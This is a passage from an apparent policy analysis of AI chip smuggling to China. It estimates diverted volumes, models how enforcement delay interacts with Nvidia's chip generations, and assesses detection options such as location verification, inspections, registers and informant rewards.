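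The detection rate matters more than any other input on this side. At 10 percent the hand calculation gives 1.5 million, and at 80 percent it gives 190,000. Epoch uses a range of 10 to 80 percent (a footnote puts the upper end at 60), with a median of about 25 percent. It based the median partly on research into detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). Epoch argues that the rate should be higher than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes the earlier shipments. That is a sensible reason to choose a fairly high rate, but no known evidence from the chip trade itself supports 25 percent over 15 or 40.

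The resale estimate starts from the sellers that journalists found in China. Reporters counted more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and nearly 100 shops a month later, though they spoke to only a minority of them. Epoch assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them moving between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Some Chinese companies arrange their own imports, so Epoch assumes that sellers handle 82 percent of the trade and scales up the total to include the rest. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch's headline figure averages the resale and diversion simulations, with more weight on diversion.

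Two earlier estimates used similar methods. CNAS put the 2024 total at around 140,000 chips, and *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, extended that work to 2025. The table shows the medians from Epoch's comparison.

| Source | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100-equivalents, 2024 | H100-equivalents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | | 103,000 | |
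| ChinaTalk | | 216,000 | | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 159,000 | 480,000 |

The estimates are closer on the number of chips than on computing power, mainly because Epoch thinks smugglers moved newer models. For 2025, it assumes a roughly even split between Nvidia's Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and the Blackwell chips that followed.

All the intervals overlap, but the three estimates are not independent, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, Epoch modelled much of its resale side on CNAS's work, and all three rely on the same news reports. There is also so little data that a single case, the Supermicro-linked indictment, raised ChinaTalk's 2025 median by 30 percent from 240,000.

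These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that remote access gave them about a million more H100-equivalents, or about two-fifths of their total. A complete account of delay would also include the three years BIS took to restrict remote access, a delay that may have given Chinese companies more computing power than any smuggling channel did.

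### Is the diversion insignificant?

Nvidia long denied that its chips were being diverted. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 (The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*). In October 2026 the company told MIT Technology Review that authorities and journalists had found only an insignificant amount compared with the capacity China already has, according to Infobae. On 3 December, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "I do believe that computers are being smuggled, with our chips in it" (Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*). He added that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

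The October statement concerns only the diversion that others have found, so it should be compared with Epoch's list of allegations, not its estimate of total diversion. The computing power on that list equals about a quarter of what China imported legally or made at home, which is a substantial share. Without the Supermicro-linked and Megaspeed cases, the share falls to between 2 and 3 percent. Nvidia's description is therefore defensible only if most of the allegations in both cases turn out to be wrong.

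Counts based only on documents are smaller still. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 56 restricted chips in Chinese university and research contracts over about six months, and 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. It says these totals almost certainly understate the volume because they include only chips named in documents. Other evidence suggests a much larger trade. Discrepancies between Chinese and Malaysian trade records are consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. US officials now believe that more than 115,000 restricted chips have reached China, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*.

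Chinese buyers probably still had reason to smuggle chips through 2025, although Nvidia also argues that Huawei's progress has removed the need. Epoch AI reports that smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which buyers would have little reason to pay if a domestic chip served them as well. According to CNAS, only two of the 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 used Chinese chips for training. Neither figure is strong evidence about 2026, when Huawei's chips may have improved and BIS had begun to consider licences for the H200. Epoch AI is unsure whether smuggling has since grown or fallen.

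### The arithmetic of a growing channel

Epoch's median estimate for 2025 averages 40,000 H100-equivalents diverted a month across all channels. On average, a month of delay that year could have let through at most that many, and only if a faster response would have closed every channel. For a single channel, the amount depends on how fast the channel grows.

Suppose a channel starts by carrying q H100-equivalents a month and doubles every T months. After t months it carries q × 2^(t/T) a month. Adding up everything it carries until a restriction stops it after D months gives the total volume, V:

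V = q × (T / ln 2) × (2^(D/T) − 1)

Here ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. The table applies the formula to a channel that starts at 1,000 H100-equivalents a month.

| Lag before the restriction | Total if the flow is steady | Total if it doubles every nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6,000 | 7,600 |
| 12 months | 12,000 | 19,700 |
| 18 months | 18,000 | 39,000 |
| 24 months | 24,000 | 69,500 |
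| 36 months | 36,000 | 195,000 |

Cutting the lag from 24 months to 12 halves the total number of chips diverted through a steady channel, but reduces it by about 72 percent if the channel's monthly volume doubles every nine months. The reduction is larger because most of the growing channel's chips move late. It carries about 1,000 H100-equivalents in its first month and 6,100 in its twenty-fourth.

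Saving a month at any step in the process has the same effect. If an analyst spots a tip or an officer gets an inspection a month sooner, and the later steps take as long as before, the restriction arrives a month earlier and prevents the last month of shipments. In a growing channel, that month is the largest. For the growing channel in the table, taking one month off a 24-month lag prevents almost 9 percent of the total, compared with 4 percent for a steady one.

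Officials can speed up decisions only about channels they know of, so the effect on total smuggling depends on the detection rate. If known channels carry a quarter of the volume, cutting their lag from 24 months to 12 reduces smuggling through them by about 72 percent, but total smuggling by only about 18 percent. At a detection rate of 10 percent, total smuggling falls by only 7 percent. Faster decisions might also deter other smugglers, but there is no good evidence on how much.

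#### Does smuggling double every nine months?

The nine months come from Epoch AI's finding that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Applying that rate to a smuggling channel is an assumption. A channel might grow with the market because more chips are available to divert, but it might also grow faster as its operators gain confidence, or stop growing when they run out of money.

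As a loose check, Epoch's median estimates of smuggled computing power rise from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, which implies a doubling time of about seven and a half months. The estimated number of chips rises more slowly, from 169,000 to 280,000, which implies a doubling time of more than 16 months. More powerful chips account for a little over half of the growth in computing power. The intervals for both years are so wide that the true growth could be much faster or slower, and two years are too few to establish a reliable trend.

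The result doesn't depend much on the exact growth rate. Halving a 24-month lag leaves a fraction 1/(1 + 2^(12/T)) of the original diverted volume, where T is the doubling time in months. The reduction is 77 percent with a doubling time of seven months, Epoch AI's January 2026 figure for worldwide computing capacity, and 62 percent with 16.5 months. Halving the lag helps much less if the channel is already in decline. If its flow halves every nine months, cutting the lag from 24 months to 12 prevents only 28 percent of the diversion, because most of the chips are diverted in the first year.

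Sales of the H20, the chip that Nvidia designed to fit the 2023 limits, are a better test because they were lawful and better recorded. Epoch AI estimates that spending on it grew from $1.75 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $4.43 billion in the first quarter of 2025, a doubling time of almost exactly nine months. By the end of March 2025, days before the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, buyers had spent about $16.4 billion. If the notice had come six months earlier, that total would have been about $8 billion, 52 percent lower. The formula predicts a 54 percent reduction when the lag is cut from 15 months to nine, while a steady flow would give 40 percent. Sales in those six months added computing power equal to roughly 100,000 H100s. This figure understates what China gained because it leaves out the H20's fast memory.

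The H20, however, had one manufacturer and open order books, while smugglers' shipments are much less regular. One Hong Kong importer traded $8.7 million of chips in one day in March 2025, shortly before new controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. The alleged $510 million surge in the Supermicro-linked case also came within a few weeks that spring. A hold in mid-April 2025 would have come before the surge, which was over by June. The average value of a month is therefore a poor guide for smuggling, and officials gain most by acting before a deadline that buyers can anticipate.

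#### Absolute volume or share of the market?

The 72 percent also depends on counting chips in absolute terms rather than measuring China's computing power relative to everyone else's. If worldwide sales and a channel's volume both double every nine months, the channel carries the same share of the world's new chips every month, perhaps 1 percent. Halving the lag halves the number of months in which China receives that share, so the saving on the relative measure drops back to 50 percent.

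The better count depends on the purpose of the controls. Absolute volume is the natural measure for limiting nuclear weapons work, because a weapons laboratory needs a certain amount of computing for its calculations, however many chips American companies own. Market share may be more informative for competition over the most capable AI models.

Either count measures what a channel carried, which may be more than China loses when the channel closes. If buyers can replace half the supply through other intermediaries, closing the channel a month earlier has half the benefit. Restricting several linked companies at once, as BIS did with Megaspeed and six others, should make the supply harder to replace.

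### The generation clock

Nvidia replaces its leading chips about every two years, so regulators can also respond too late to restrict a chip before its successor arrives. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, date the H100 to 2022, the B200 to 2024 and the improved B300 to 2025. Release dates are a poor starting point for measuring how late a response is, because months can pass before anyone can buy a new chip in quantity. The table therefore also gives the first quarter of large sales.

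| Generation | Released or unveiled | First quarter of volume sales | Sales in that quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 2022 | By January–March 2023 | $1.8 billion |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 2024 | November 2024–January 2025 | $11 billion |
| Rubin | Winter 2025–26 | August–October 2026 | Nearly $20 billion |

The Hopper figure comes from Epoch AI, whose series begins in 2023, so some volume sales may have come slightly earlier. Nvidia reported billions of dollars of Blackwell sales in the chip's first quarter, and its finance chief put the figure at $11 billion, according to Jon Peddie Research. Nvidia (2026) announced on 31 May that Rubin was ramping into full production. Rubin's first quarter of production shipments ended on 25 October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

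By this measure, Blackwell followed Hopper after about 21 months, and Rubin followed Blackwell after another 21. These figures don't count the B300 as a separate generation because it is only about 11 percent faster than the B200 on 16-bit calculations, whereas the B200 is more than twice as fast as the H100. Counting it would shorten the cycle, since it reached volume in the second quarter of 2025. The shorter cycle might matter to a buyer that mainly runs trained models, because the B300 gains more on lower-precision work.

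To turn these dates into a deadline, suppose that a generation sells evenly over a window of W months and that a diversion channel opens on the first day. A restriction that comes after a delay of D months misses a fraction D/W of the generation's sales. With a delay of 18 months and a window of 24, it misses 75 percent.

The same calculation gives the longest lag that still lets a restriction cover a given share of the window. To cover a share c, the lag can be no longer than (1 − c) × W. For a 24-month window, covering half requires a restriction within 12 months of the first diverted shipment, and covering three quarters requires one within six months. For a 21-month window, the limits are about ten months and five months. If officials treat every yearly upgrade as a new generation, the limits are six months and three months.

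Enforcement missed all of these deadlines in the known cases. In the Megaspeed case, the decision lag alone was at least 23 months, longer than the 21 months between hardware generations. In the Supermicro-linked case, the detection lag was probably 14 to 20 months, so even an immediate decision would have covered less than half of a 24-month window.

### Where the clock misleads

The D/W calculation is simple enough for planning, but it makes the deadline look too strict in some respects and too lenient in others.

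The deadline applies to finding and closing the channels buyers use to get round the licence requirement, and to chips like the H20 that are designed to fall outside the performance thresholds. It does not apply to the requirement itself, because the thresholds already cover each faster chip from its first sale.

Sales of a chip generation also rise and fall over time, and they continue after its successor arrives. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide spending on the H100 and H200 started low, peaked in the third quarter of 2024 and fell to almost nothing by the end of 2025, a run of about three years. The table compares that curve with the flat 24-month window.

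| Lag from the start of volume sales | Share missed, flat 24-month window | Share missed, estimated H100 and H200 spending |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 25% | 5% |
| 12 months | 50% | 23% |
| 18 months | 75% | 51% |
| 24 months | 100% | 85% |

A response after 18 months would have covered about half of the spending on Hopper's actual curve, and a response after 12 months about three quarters. Under the flat window, the response would have to come six months sooner to cover the same shares.

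That extra time may not be available again. Hopper was scarce in 2023, and buyers spent only $28 billion on it in its first four quarters in the data series. They spent about $90 billion on Blackwell in its first four, and Rubin's sales have started faster still. Analysts can't yet calculate what share of a generation's total sales comes that early, because Blackwell's sales were still growing when Rubin arrived. But a year's delay now leaves far more hardware uncovered than it did in 2023.

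On present evidence, 12 months from the first diverted shipment to a restriction is a reasonable target. A restriction by then would cover half of a generation's sales if they are spread evenly over 24 months, and about three quarters if they follow Hopper's curve. A six-month target would be safer for a fast-selling generation, but no well-documented channel has been restricted nearly that quickly.

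Smugglers also seem to lag behind the market. Epoch splits smuggled chips in 2025 evenly between Hopper and Blackwell, while Hopper received only about an eighth of worldwide spending on the two. Blackwell chips cost more each, but not nearly enough to explain the difference. Smugglers may have been selling old stock, or their customers' data centres may not have been able to house Blackwell's larger systems. Closing a Hopper channel in 2025 still stopped a good deal of trade, even though most lawful buyers had moved to Blackwell.

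#### Channels that outlive a generation

An established diversion channel can switch to a new chip generation as soon as its suppliers do. The Supermicro-linked channel allegedly opened in the first half of 2024, when Hopper was the leading product, and Epoch AI dates the channel's first B200 diversions to April 2025. The buyer did not have to find a new supplier or pass new checks to get Blackwell servers, so it was ready for them within months of their volume launch. Officials may get no warning when an existing buyer upgrades, because its orders may not stand out the way a new company's first large orders would.

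This makes delay in closing an old channel more harmful than D/W implies, because the harm continues into the next generation. But a restriction that comes late for one product can also come early for the next. BIS's hold on the Supermicro-linked buyer came late for Hopper, but no more than ten months into Blackwell's volume sales. By then the channel had allegedly carried a great many Blackwell servers. It could have carried more, since more than half of Blackwell's 21 months before Rubin's arrival remained.

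#### Chips that keep working

A restriction does not affect chips that have already arrived. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an AI chip at three to six years, so a processor diverted at the launch of one generation could still be running after the next one or two have replaced it. If a channel carries 1,000 chips a month, each month of delay gives the buyer between 36,000 and 72,000 chip-months of computing. If officials close a channel after 24 months instead of 12, the chips that arrive in those additional 12 months will be in service for years after officials close the case.

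Chips lose importance as they age. According to Epoch AI, the performance a dollar buys has doubled about every 1.7 years since 2023, and older Nvidia generations tend to fall below half of the company's total installed computing power about four years after their introduction. A lawful buyer would eventually replace old chips to save electricity and space. A buyer that cannot easily get newer chips has more reason to keep the old ones running, so diverted hardware may stay in use longer than the same model elsewhere.

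Difficulty getting repairs could shorten a smuggled cluster's life, however. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service one and that it is unclear how well other engineers could fix it. Training a model requires thousands of chips to work together, so a few faults that can't be repaired may leave many working chips idle. Estimates of the smuggled total do not subtract chips that have burnt out, so the number still working is presumably lower than 660,000 H100-equivalents.

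A late restriction can make this problem worse for the buyer. An Entity List entry covers processors and many of the replacement parts that keep an older data centre running. It also blocks lawful purchases of the next generation of chips. Losing those future purchases may be the main effect on a buyer that has already filled its data centre with Hopper or Blackwell chips.

BIS listed Megaspeed, for example, on 23 November 2026, about two years after Blackwell reached volume sales but only about four months after the start of Rubin's first quarter of production shipments. If Rubin also leads the market for 21 months, about four-fifths of that period remained when BIS acted. The benefit depends on Megaspeed's owners and customers not buying Rubin chips through another company that BIS hasn't identified.

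## Finding diverted chips sooner

To restrict a channel within 12 months of its first diverted shipment, officials have to notice the diversion in the first few months, because investigating and deciding also take time. In the Supermicro-linked case, detection alone apparently took 14 to 20 months, and the only known inspection of the buyer's servers came even later.

### How often someone has to look

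Suppose inspectors visit a data centre every P months and a visit always reveals missing chips. A diversion that starts the day after a visit goes unnoticed until the next one, so the detection lag is at most P months. The lag averages P/2 months if the diversion is equally likely to start at any time. If each visit has a probability p of revealing the diversion, the average rises to P × (1/p − 1/2) months.

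| Time between checks | Longest lag, perfect checks | Average lag, perfect checks | Average lag if a check works half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 24 months | 12 months | 36 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 6 months | 18 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 3 months | 9 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 1 month | 1 month | 0.5 months | 1.5 months |

To meet the 12-month target, an agency that needs six months to decide has six months left to detect diversion. Yearly checks that always catch diversion would detect it within six months on average. Checks that catch it only half the time would have to take place every four months to achieve the same average.

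The last column is probably optimistic, because the formula treats each check as independent of earlier ones. A company that has fooled one inspector will probably fool the next one who follows the same routine.

Surprise inspections also find diversion somewhat more slowly. If inspectors choose a random date within each calendar year, the average lag for perfect checks is seven months, compared with six for inspections exactly a year apart, and the longest is nearly 24 months instead of 12. If they instead visit with a probability of one in 12 each month, the average is about a year, and roughly one diversion in 20 runs for almost three years. A random date within a fixed period is the better compromise between surprise and speed.

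BIS has too few inspectors for frequent visits. If 500 foreign data centres held restricted chips (an invented number), visiting each of them every three months would take 2,000 visits a year, more than all the end-use checks BIS made in fiscal 2025.

### How a chip can show where it is

Location verification lets a computer check where chips are over a network, as often as every day. Each advanced AI chip contains its own secret cryptographic key. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip uses its key to compute a reply that no other chip could produce. The server checks the reply and records how long it took. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls this a challenge-response protocol. The number is new each time, so nobody can replay an old reply from a machine closer to the server.

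The time a chip takes to reply limits how far away it can be. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond and must travel there and back, so the chip can be at most about 100 km away for each millisecond between the question and the reply. A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts it within about 1,000 km. The true distance is usually a good deal shorter, because cables do not run straight and the chip needs time to compute its answer.

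The reply time needed to rule out mainland China depends on where the server is. A 10-millisecond reply, which puts the chip within 1,000 km, is enough for a server in Singapore, because the island of Hainan, in China's far south, is nearly 2,000 km away. A server in Bangkok would need a reply in under 8 milliseconds, because the Chinese province of Yunnan begins only about 800 km away.

With several servers, each reply time defines a circle on the map, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the best accuracy is about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which warehouse it is in. Satellite positioning is more precise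 outdoors, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through a data centre's walls.

A fast reply is much better evidence of a chip's location than a slow one. Congestion or a roundabout cable route can delay the reply from a chip that has not moved, so a slow reply does not show that the chip is elsewhere. A fast reply sets an upper limit on the chip's distance, though the limit is not absolute. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, so the 1,000 km limit in the example would rise to 1,500 km if the signals went by radio.

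*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) warns that operators can manipulate network delays in both directions and that an attacker could take over a landmark server. It recommends placing these servers densely around high-risk countries and requiring owners to register each chip to a specific site. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the technology, argues that a large data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips at once, which is much harder than faking one.

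### What a missing reply means

A smuggler is unlikely to let a chip in Shenzhen respond to an American server. Most diverted chips would stop responding or never start, so officials would have to treat a missing response as a warning. But chips that haven't been diverted also stop responding when they break, lose their connection or sit in storage.

Hardware faults alone would regularly produce these cases. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, operators of a million monitored chips would replace 4,500 a year, or about 12 a day. Nobody would notice one missing eight-chip server among those, but 5,000 chips vanishing from a single data centre would be obvious. Location verification therefore works best against bulk diversion, which accounts for most of the computing power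 in the known allegations.

Someone has to decide how long a chip can go without reporting before an investigator asks about it. If 1 percent of a million chips are offline on an ordinary day, a one-day limit would generate 10,000 queries daily. A 30-day limit would screen out most network failures and still cut the detection lag to about a month, down from 14 to 20 months.

Chips in transit are harder to locate, because they cannot respond to landmark servers until somebody installs and connects them. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers stopped 72 servers worth $13 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to the OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). The shippers had declared them as computer components.

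A deadline for the first reply would narrow this gap. Suppose the rules had required every server to send its first reply from its declared site within 60 days of delivery. If the prosecutors' account is right and the earliest diverted servers in the Supermicro-linked case never ran at that site, the missing replies would have raised an alarm 12 to 18 months before BIS asked for its hold. This assumes that the buyer could not have faked the replies and that someone would have followed up on the alarm.

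The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that backs compulsory location checks, suggests periodic on-site audits for data centres that stay disconnected from outside networks for security reasons. Researchers have demonstrated a basic version of the method on an older chip, Nvidia's H100, but chips already sold need a software update, and anyone who has diverted a chip has good reason not to install it.

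Location checks also don't identify who is using a chip. A processor in Malaysia would pass every check even if a Chinese company were renting it.

### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia already has a product that does much of this. Before its release, TRT World described it as optional software that estimates a chip's location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. It was to work first on Blackwell chips, and Nvidia was studying support for the older Hopper and Ampere generations. In December 2025, Nvidia presented it as Fleet Intelligence, a way for customers to monitor their chips' health. Nvidia confirmed that the software could show which country a chip was in but would not comment on its use against smuggling, according to Infobae. Customers could get it for free from May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

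On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive testified in the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI computing to use the software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that it covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date.

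The 100,000 chips already covered are a small part of the problem. Megaspeed alone would have imported as many in six months at the rate its Malaysian imports reached in November 2025. The customers who installed the software while it was optional are also the least likely to be diverting chips, so the new requirement matters much more than the number already covered. Its value will depend on which companies Nvidia includes. The requirement could well apply to a cloud company fronting for bulk purchases, but shell companies that buy small lots from resellers are not cloud companies.

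It is also unclear how quickly a warning would reach the government. Nvidia describes the tool as verifying location for Commerce Department audits. If Commerce looked at the data twice a year, it would learn of a missing chip three months late on average, even with daily location checks, unless Nvidia reported the loss before the audit. A supplier may be slow to report a customer it earns money from.

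### What Congress may require

The Chip Security Act would make checks compulsory. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which the bill's House sponsor proposed in June, would add it to the annual defence bill. The amendment would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips sent abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip has gone illegally to a country under a US arms embargo.

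Commerce could accept mechanisms that are not electronic, such as periodic on-site audits or periodic statements from an American-headquartered company that it has kept continuous control of its chips. It could also accept replies to a landmark server, or anything else it finds convincing, and it could set different requirements for different regions and companies. The bill's effect on detection lag therefore depends on what Commerce chooses to require. Yearly audits would leave an average lag of at least six months, while network checks with a 30-day limit would leave a lag of about one month.

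The June text also makes the reporting duty optional. Commerce's rule "may" require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm a chip's location, after a reasonable time to verify or repair it. Without that duty, a company could know for months that its chips' locations were unconfirmed and not tell BIS.

Senator Tim Scott agreed on 3 December 2026 to include the bill in the final defence package, according to Eastland in Business Standard. His was the last approval the bill needed from congressional leaders. Negotiators reportedly made few changes. Congress still has to pass the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

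If the bill becomes law this month and Commerce takes the full year, the requirement will arrive about 17 months after the start of Rubin's first quarter of volume sales. Nvidia's previous two generations each led the market for about 21 months, so the rule could arrive after most of Rubin's time as the leading chip has passed. The original bill allowed only 180 days. Transformer reports one estimate that the software could be ready in as little as six months. A major change in chip design usually takes two to three years, but the June text requires no hardware changes.

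#### What it would cost

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 CSET report, compared the methods. According to Infobae, the report found network checks the cheapest, and MIT Technology Review considers them the hardest to evade. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) discussed the report with one of its authors.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that location verification would cost under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. The second figure matches an estimate in *Transformer* of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each a year. Spread over a million chips, the top of that range is $12.50 per chip a year, and each chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives a lower figure of under $1 million to set up a system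 and run it for several years, presumably with a much smaller network.

The government would also have to pay people to write the rules and handle licence applications. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that this work would require ten full-time employees and cost $12 million between 2026 and 2031. That estimate does not include a large staff to investigate alerts.

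#### The industry's and China's objections

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups called the proposed tracking "burdensome" and asked for a full feasibility review before any legislation, according to Transformer. In March 2026 the association objected that the requirements were new, untested and potentially unworkable. Nvidia is a member, but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says the company's representatives told him privately that they could comply. He told MIT Technology Review that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

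Nvidia's November announcement makes it hard to argue that the technology is unworkable. A better objection is that the software, which works for 100,000 chips with cooperative owners, has not been tested against owners who want to deceive it. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness highly, but they base that rating on their judgement, not on trials.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that mandatory location checks would create new vulnerabilities in American chips and the systems that use them. This is a reasonable worry about any software that has privileged access to a chip and responds to outside messages. But the check itself needs only the chip's identity and reply time, and does not expose the data the chip is processing.

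China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether such features could give the United States hidden access to Chinese systems. Nvidia says its chips contain no back doors or "kill switches", which would let someone disable them remotely. The June text of the bill says that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a kill switch or anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's security. It does not ban them, although the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the bill explicitly forbids back doors. The text may not reassure foreign buyers who distrust the United States.

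If enough buyers turned to Chinese suppliers, the checks would cover fewer chips and American companies would lose sales. That seems unlikely on a large scale soon, since Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The June text also allows Commerce to waive the requirement if, among other conditions, it puts an undue burden on American competitiveness.

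### A register of sales and transfers

BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export, according to a researcher quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. A register would record every controlled chip's serial number, owner and location, and the holder would have to update the entry at each sale or move. An inspector who finds 800 servers in a building could then check whether there should be 1,000.

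The register would reveal diversion mostly through contradictions. A reseller might report selling 2,000 chips to a company that reports receiving 1,200, or a chip registered in Thailand might appear in a repair request from someone other than its registered owner. Monthly reports could expose the first kind of discrepancy within about two months of the sale. The second kind would be found only if someone happened to request a repair.

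A register fails when both parties to a sale lie, or when a front company accurately reports what it bought but falsely claims that it still has the chips. Avellar and Grunewald similarly rate checks of export documents as low in effectiveness because people can forge them. They also doubt that every foreign reseller and government would cooperate. The register would help most when combined with physical or network checks that can test each entry.

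The June version of the Chip Security Act would let Commerce keep such a record and require companies in the supply chain to provide the information. Foreign governments could monitor some of the transfers that American sellers never see. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said that Washington had asked his country to monitor every incoming shipment of Nvidia chips, and that he had formed a task force to tighten the rules (Fortune, 2025).

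### Inspections that are harder to fool

On-site inspection can work without any special function in the chip, but inspectors have to do more than count the equipment. Prosecutors in the Supermicro-linked case allege that the defendants set out non-working replicas with copied labels for an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend confirming that the equipment runs and checking the credentials of the people who show it. Inspectors could also verify the identity of a sample of running chips cryptographically, a check that a copied serial number would not pass.

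Auditing by remote video is cheaper. An auditor tells the data centre's staff where to walk with a camera, which racks to open and which serial numbers to show, without giving them the route in advance. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as only moderately effective, partly because AI can now generate convincing live video. BIS could accredit private auditors to do this, but no accreditation system exists yet.

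Their most unusual proposal is for BIS to pick chips at random by serial number and give their owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate, which would examine and return them. An owner who had shipped the chips to China would struggle to get them back in time.

If a fraction f of a site's chips is missing and BIS asks for a sample of n, the probability that the sample includes at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − f)^n. With 10 percent of the chips missing, a request for 20 has an 88 percent chance of exposing the diversion. With 1 percent missing, the chance is only 18 percent, and BIS would need to ask for about 300 chips to reach 95 percent. Few data centres would accept a request that large. A network check can query every chip, so it avoids this trade-off.

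Avellar and Grunewald expect the burden to be small because data centres already swap out faulty chips. But their evidence comes from older A100 and H100 systems. Nvidia's current racks link 72 processors, so removing one could interrupt more work.

Inspectors can also search too narrowly. International nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s, partly because they concentrated on declared facilities. Chip inspectors would make a similar mistake if they checked only the data centres that owners have registered.

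### Paying informants

Employees can know about a diversion from its first day, long before there is a customs record or a missing reply. No early tip to BIS is publicly known in the Supermicro-linked case. A tip in October 2024, when the supplier's compliance staff first paused shipments, would have cut the detection lag to about 4 to 10 months and given officials half a year to act before the alleged surge in spring 2025.

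The Foundation for American Innovation argues that a second bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would deter smugglers further by rewarding people who report violations of the chip controls. The best-known American precedent is the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for reporting financial fraud, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the money collected in large cases. At those rates, rewards from BIS's $108 million in civil penalties for fiscal 2025 would have totalled about $11 million to $32 million if every case had started with a tip.

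Paying informants a share of the penalty may not work as well for chip smuggling. The government might never collect anything from a shell company abroad, and an informant whose case ends in a settlement could wait five years or more to be paid. A warehouse worker in Bangkok or Kuala Lumpur who risks retaliation will probably care more about a quick, certain payment. BIS could offer a fixed reward when a tip leads it to missing chips, whatever happens in court later. It would also have to screen out false tips, including those that companies send to harm a competitor.

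### Searching public records

Trade statistics can reveal smuggling because two governments record the same shipment. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 combined, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have a reason to mislabel goods as they leave Malaysia but less reason to mislead Chinese customs. For example, the shipment seized in Kuala Lumpur was declared as components, so it would not have appeared in Malaysia's count of server exports.

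Such gaps also have innocent causes. Importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they think the goods are going, so a Malaysian server that reaches China through Singapore can appear in China's figures for imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures for exports to China. The statistics also do not separate AI servers from ordinary ones.

Epoch AI published the comparison on 17 September 2026, more than eight months after the end of the period and about 32 months after its start. The trade data come out much sooner. Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics Bulletin December 2025* (2026) appeared on 20 January 2026, less than three weeks after the month it covers, though detailed figures by product and country can take longer. An analyst who compared the two countries' figures every month might have spotted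 the gap within a few months after it opened. The figures would have pointed to a country and a type of product, but investigators would still have had to find the company.

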